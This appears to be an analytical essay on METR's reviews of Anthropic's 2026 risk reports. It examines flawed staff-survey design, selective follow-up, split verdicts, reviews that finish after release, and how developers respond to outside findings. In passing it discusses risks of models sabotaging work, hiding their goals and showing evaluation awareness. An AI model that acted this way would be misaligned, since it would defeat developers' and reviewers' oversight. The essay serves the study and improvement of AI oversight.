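The error had made the model look more dangerous, so Anthropic had no obvious motive for it. But a similar fault in another experiment could just as easily produce a falsely reassuring result. Suppose a report relies on 20 experiments and a reader thinks each has an independent 2% chance of a serious unnoticed fault. The chance of at least one such fault is 33%. If the admitted error leads the reader to raise the 2% estimate to 4%, that chance rises to 56%. One admitted mistake can therefore reasonably lower a reader's confidence in the whole report, even if correcting that mistake helps the developer's case.

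### The review of the automated research section

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that AI could automate scientific research and so speed up the arrival of more dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, which it considered a good early proxy for other fields. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

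Anthropic again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. This time METR had seen the questions. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was one in a million, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low, even if every employee chose "unlikely".

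The wording may also have influenced employees' answers. The title named the threshold, and the opening lines told employees that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead employees to understate what the model could do.

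Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But selective follow-up can bias a survey even without pressure, because it corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose 30 of 100 employees believe a model has crossed a threshold, and 10% of each group answer wrongly because they misread the question. The survey then records 34 "yes" answers, 27 correct and 7 mistaken. If the company checks only these, it removes the 7 mistakes and reports 27, but never finds the 3 employees who mistakenly answered "no".

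The follow-up also led to the miscounted answer. One of the five employees never directly answered the question afterwards, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model was below the threshold. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR had itself repeated the mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers, and it discovered the error only through further correspondence.

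METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Anthropic's employees were using much newer models, so they may not have made the same error, but the trial is a reason to prefer measurements to people's own estimates.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. If AI does a share *f* of the work almost instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. For example, if researchers spend 80% of their time writing code, running experiments and analysing results, automating all of that would make research five times as fast, even though people still chose its direction. The gain would be smaller if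 experiments had to wait for computers. METR considered this gap a significant issue.

Later events supported this objection. METR's November investigation found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control. Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. The two figures measure different things, since faster work on one task need not speed up the whole company equally. Still, the gap between them shows how misleading it would be to estimate overall progress from a staff survey.

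Anthropic also did not explicitly argue that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in other fields. METR thought this claim was probably true, but did not investigate it closely because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields, and after months of public use, no one had credibly reported the model substantially automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how its staff used the model and how fast its models were improving. METR found this information useful but not enough on its own.

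### How to read a split verdict

When a reviewer finds that a conclusion is right but the evidence for it is inadequate, readers should be reassured about the model but worried about how the developer assessed it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR came later, some of it from the release itself. If the model had been dangerous, the survey might have looked much the same, and the public would have found out by using the model.

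The verdict also provides little evidence about the next model. Suppose a developer uses a weak method on ten models, only the last of which is harmful. Even if the method approves every model, it will be right about the first nine, and reviewers may agree each time for their own reasons, so its record will look good until the tenth. A reader should therefore ask whether the developer has replaced the method the reviewer criticised.

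A risk report is supposed to let other people check the company's decision, so Anthropic should have included the evidence that really persuaded it, or shown that evidence to the reviewer and told readers so. Anthropic has a partial defence, because it had private evidence that METR found meaningful, and the engineers who use a model every day may know its limits better than any test can show. A company can also make a good decision and explain it poorly.

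METR's summary grades obscure the split. In its updated review, METR graded both the automated research conclusion and the sabotage report's overall conclusion as having significant issues with rigour, sufficient information and METR's agreement. Yet METR would only have been less confident about sabotage without the evidence from public use, while it would probably have rejected the automated research conclusion without evidence from elsewhere.

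The cause is METR's definition of "critical", which depends on whether METR disagrees with the report's conclusion. METR explained that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have classified some issues as critical if Anthropic had not provided enough. Evidence that Anthropic did not present therefore improved Anthropic's grade for rigour. A reviewer could avoid this by calling an issue critical whenever the developer's evidence fails to support its conclusion, even if the reviewer agrees with that conclusion for other reasons. METR would then have reported a critical issue with the rigour of the automated research section while still agreeing with its conclusion, and readers could have seen the problem immediately.

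In November, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because models are supposed to cross such a threshold before they become seriously dangerous. But someone who read only that METR "agreed the risk was low" would miss the more important disagreement about the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. If so, one of the two conditions for a compulsory external review has been met.

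### Why METR reviewed both versions

METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the report within six days. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and revised texts and recommended that readers use the review of the original. It did the same for the automated research section.

The first version of a report is better evidence of how well the developer assesses risk without help, because a better grade for the second version partly reflects the reviewer's work in pointing out mistakes. The first version is therefore more useful for deciding how far to trust the same company's next report, which may not get a close review. Readers who want to rely on the current text need the second version.

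Comparing the two versions also shows which problems a company can fix by rewriting. METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review of the revised sabotage report. One significant issue was that Anthropic had based its argument too heavily on reinforcement learning as the source of misaligned goals, although other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not made clear which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR now fully agreed with the claim about Anthropic's training, but it was still uncertain whether the model could hide its goals, and it kept its two major objections. Six days is enough time to explain an argument better, but probably not to design and run a convincing new test.

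The updated review of the automated research section is more provisional, because Anthropic had not yet made the changes. METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements employees were asked to imagine. On that basis, METR removed one significant and one minor issue.

### Evidence that reviews change reports

METR listed fewer issues in the later version of each of the three reviews. It published the totals for the pilot, and the other totals are counts of the issues it listed.

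| Review | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

In the pilot, the number of issues fell from 23 to 12. METR cautions that some of the later issues were new, so more than 11 of the original ones disappeared. It adds that Anthropic dealt with some points in conversation or separate written answers. An issue can disappear because the developer ran a new analysis, explained an old one, narrowed a claim or persuaded the reviewer that the objection was wrong. The count therefore measures how much the two organisations still disagree about a text, and it can fall by half even if the model is no safer.

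Checking whether the same criticism comes back in the next report is more informative. In October 2025, METR advised Anthropic to develop ways of estimating the upper limit of what models can do on tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours, and to make more predictions about their performance. Four months later, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to estimate the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities, and METR complained about the lack of such methods and predictions. METR also raised evaluation awareness as a significant issue in both reviews.

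The 2025 report relied on the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, where weaker safeguards might give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic left this useful claim out of the 2026 report. METR called the omission a significant issue and still listed it after the revision. In fairness to Anthropic, tests of very long tasks are hard to build, and four months is a short time to build them.

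METR's questions in the pilot had some effect beyond the text, since Anthropic said the drafting and the reviews supported changes in how it trains models. None of the three published reviews reports that Anthropic delayed, restricted or withdrew a model as a result. Reviewers could learn more about their influence by listing every recommendation from the previous review and recording whether the developer carried it out, rejected it with reasons or ignored it.

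A company can also accept a criticism without acting on it. thezvi complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in its August report but left the report's conclusions unchanged. That may be reasonable if the objection is small, but the company should then explain why the conclusion still holds.

### How companies respond to outside findings

The METR reviews involve one company that invited the criticism, so they may give too favourable an impression of the industry. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, is much broader. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classified 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model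 or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 findings had some documented influence on policy, but only one led to binding action.

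Companies may have acted on more than the 14% of findings that have a documented response. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or include the fix in a general update without crediting whoever found the weakness. If companies publicly attribute only one in four of their fixes, a documented response rate of 14% would be consistent with a real rate of 56%. Most of the reports also came from direct tests of models, not reviews of a developer's argument, so the figures may not apply to reviews of safety documents.

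But when a developer doesn't disclose a fix, the public cannot be confident that it exists, and other developers cannot learn from it. The Belfer Center analysis compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, remedy, verification and follow-up. A developer with a good security reason for secrecy could still tell the evaluator what it had changed and let the evaluator confirm publicly that the fix worked.

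Anthropic's reply to the November assessment was prompt and public, but it would probably not meet the Belfer Center's standard because it promised new steps without naming specific measures. Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and ETV Bharat quoted his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. He said the analysis would cover the company's position under its safety framework and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

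### Reviews that finish after release

All three METR reviews finished after customers had the model. The automated research review took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, and ended 81 days after Opus 4.6 came out. By then Anthropic and selected outside organisations were using the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. METR said its review did not apply to that model.

Deeper reviews tend to take longer. METR spent 11 weeks on the November investigation, and the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took roughly four person-months. Waiting for such reviews is costly for developers, and rivals may not wait. A late review can still lead the developer to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and it can improve the next report. But it cannot undo harm already done or recover model weights the developer has made public.

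Some of this work doesn't need a finished model. METR could have criticised the survey's title, lowest answer and follow-up plan before anyone had trained Opus 4.6. A developer could send a reviewer its survey questions, test designs and decision rules months in advance, then ask for a shorter check of the results before release.

### Whether criticism discourages disclosure

A developer that shares more evidence gives reviewers more to criticize. METR could object to the survey's answer options and table heading because Anthropic had voluntarily shown it the questions, and it knew about the miscounted answer and the SHADE-Arena problems because Anthropic disclosed them. A company that shared only its public report would have avoided all of these criticisms. If journalists or customers compare companies by the number of issues in their reviews, they will penalize the company that shared the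 most.

Disclosure can also help a developer. METR dropped three objections to the first version of the sabotage report after Anthropic privately provided explanations, and reduced another from significant to minor. Without those explanations, all four objections would have remained at their original severity.

So far, criticism does not seem to have led Anthropic to cut off METR's access. Later in 2026 the company gave METR much greater access, including interviews with its researchers. It gave competition, rather than the harshness of earlier reviews, as its reason for the heavy redactions in November. One company's behaviour over a year is weak evidence about the industry, and nobody can know how many developers, if any, decided against inviting a reviewer after reading what METR wrote about Anthropic.

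Reviewers can reduce the penalty for openness without softening their criticism. METR already grades information separately, so a developer can get credit for disclosing evidence even if it turns out to be weak. A reviewer could also mark which faults the developer volunteered and list the subjects it refused to discuss. Readers would then be much less impressed by a short list of issues if the developer had refused to discuss many subjects.
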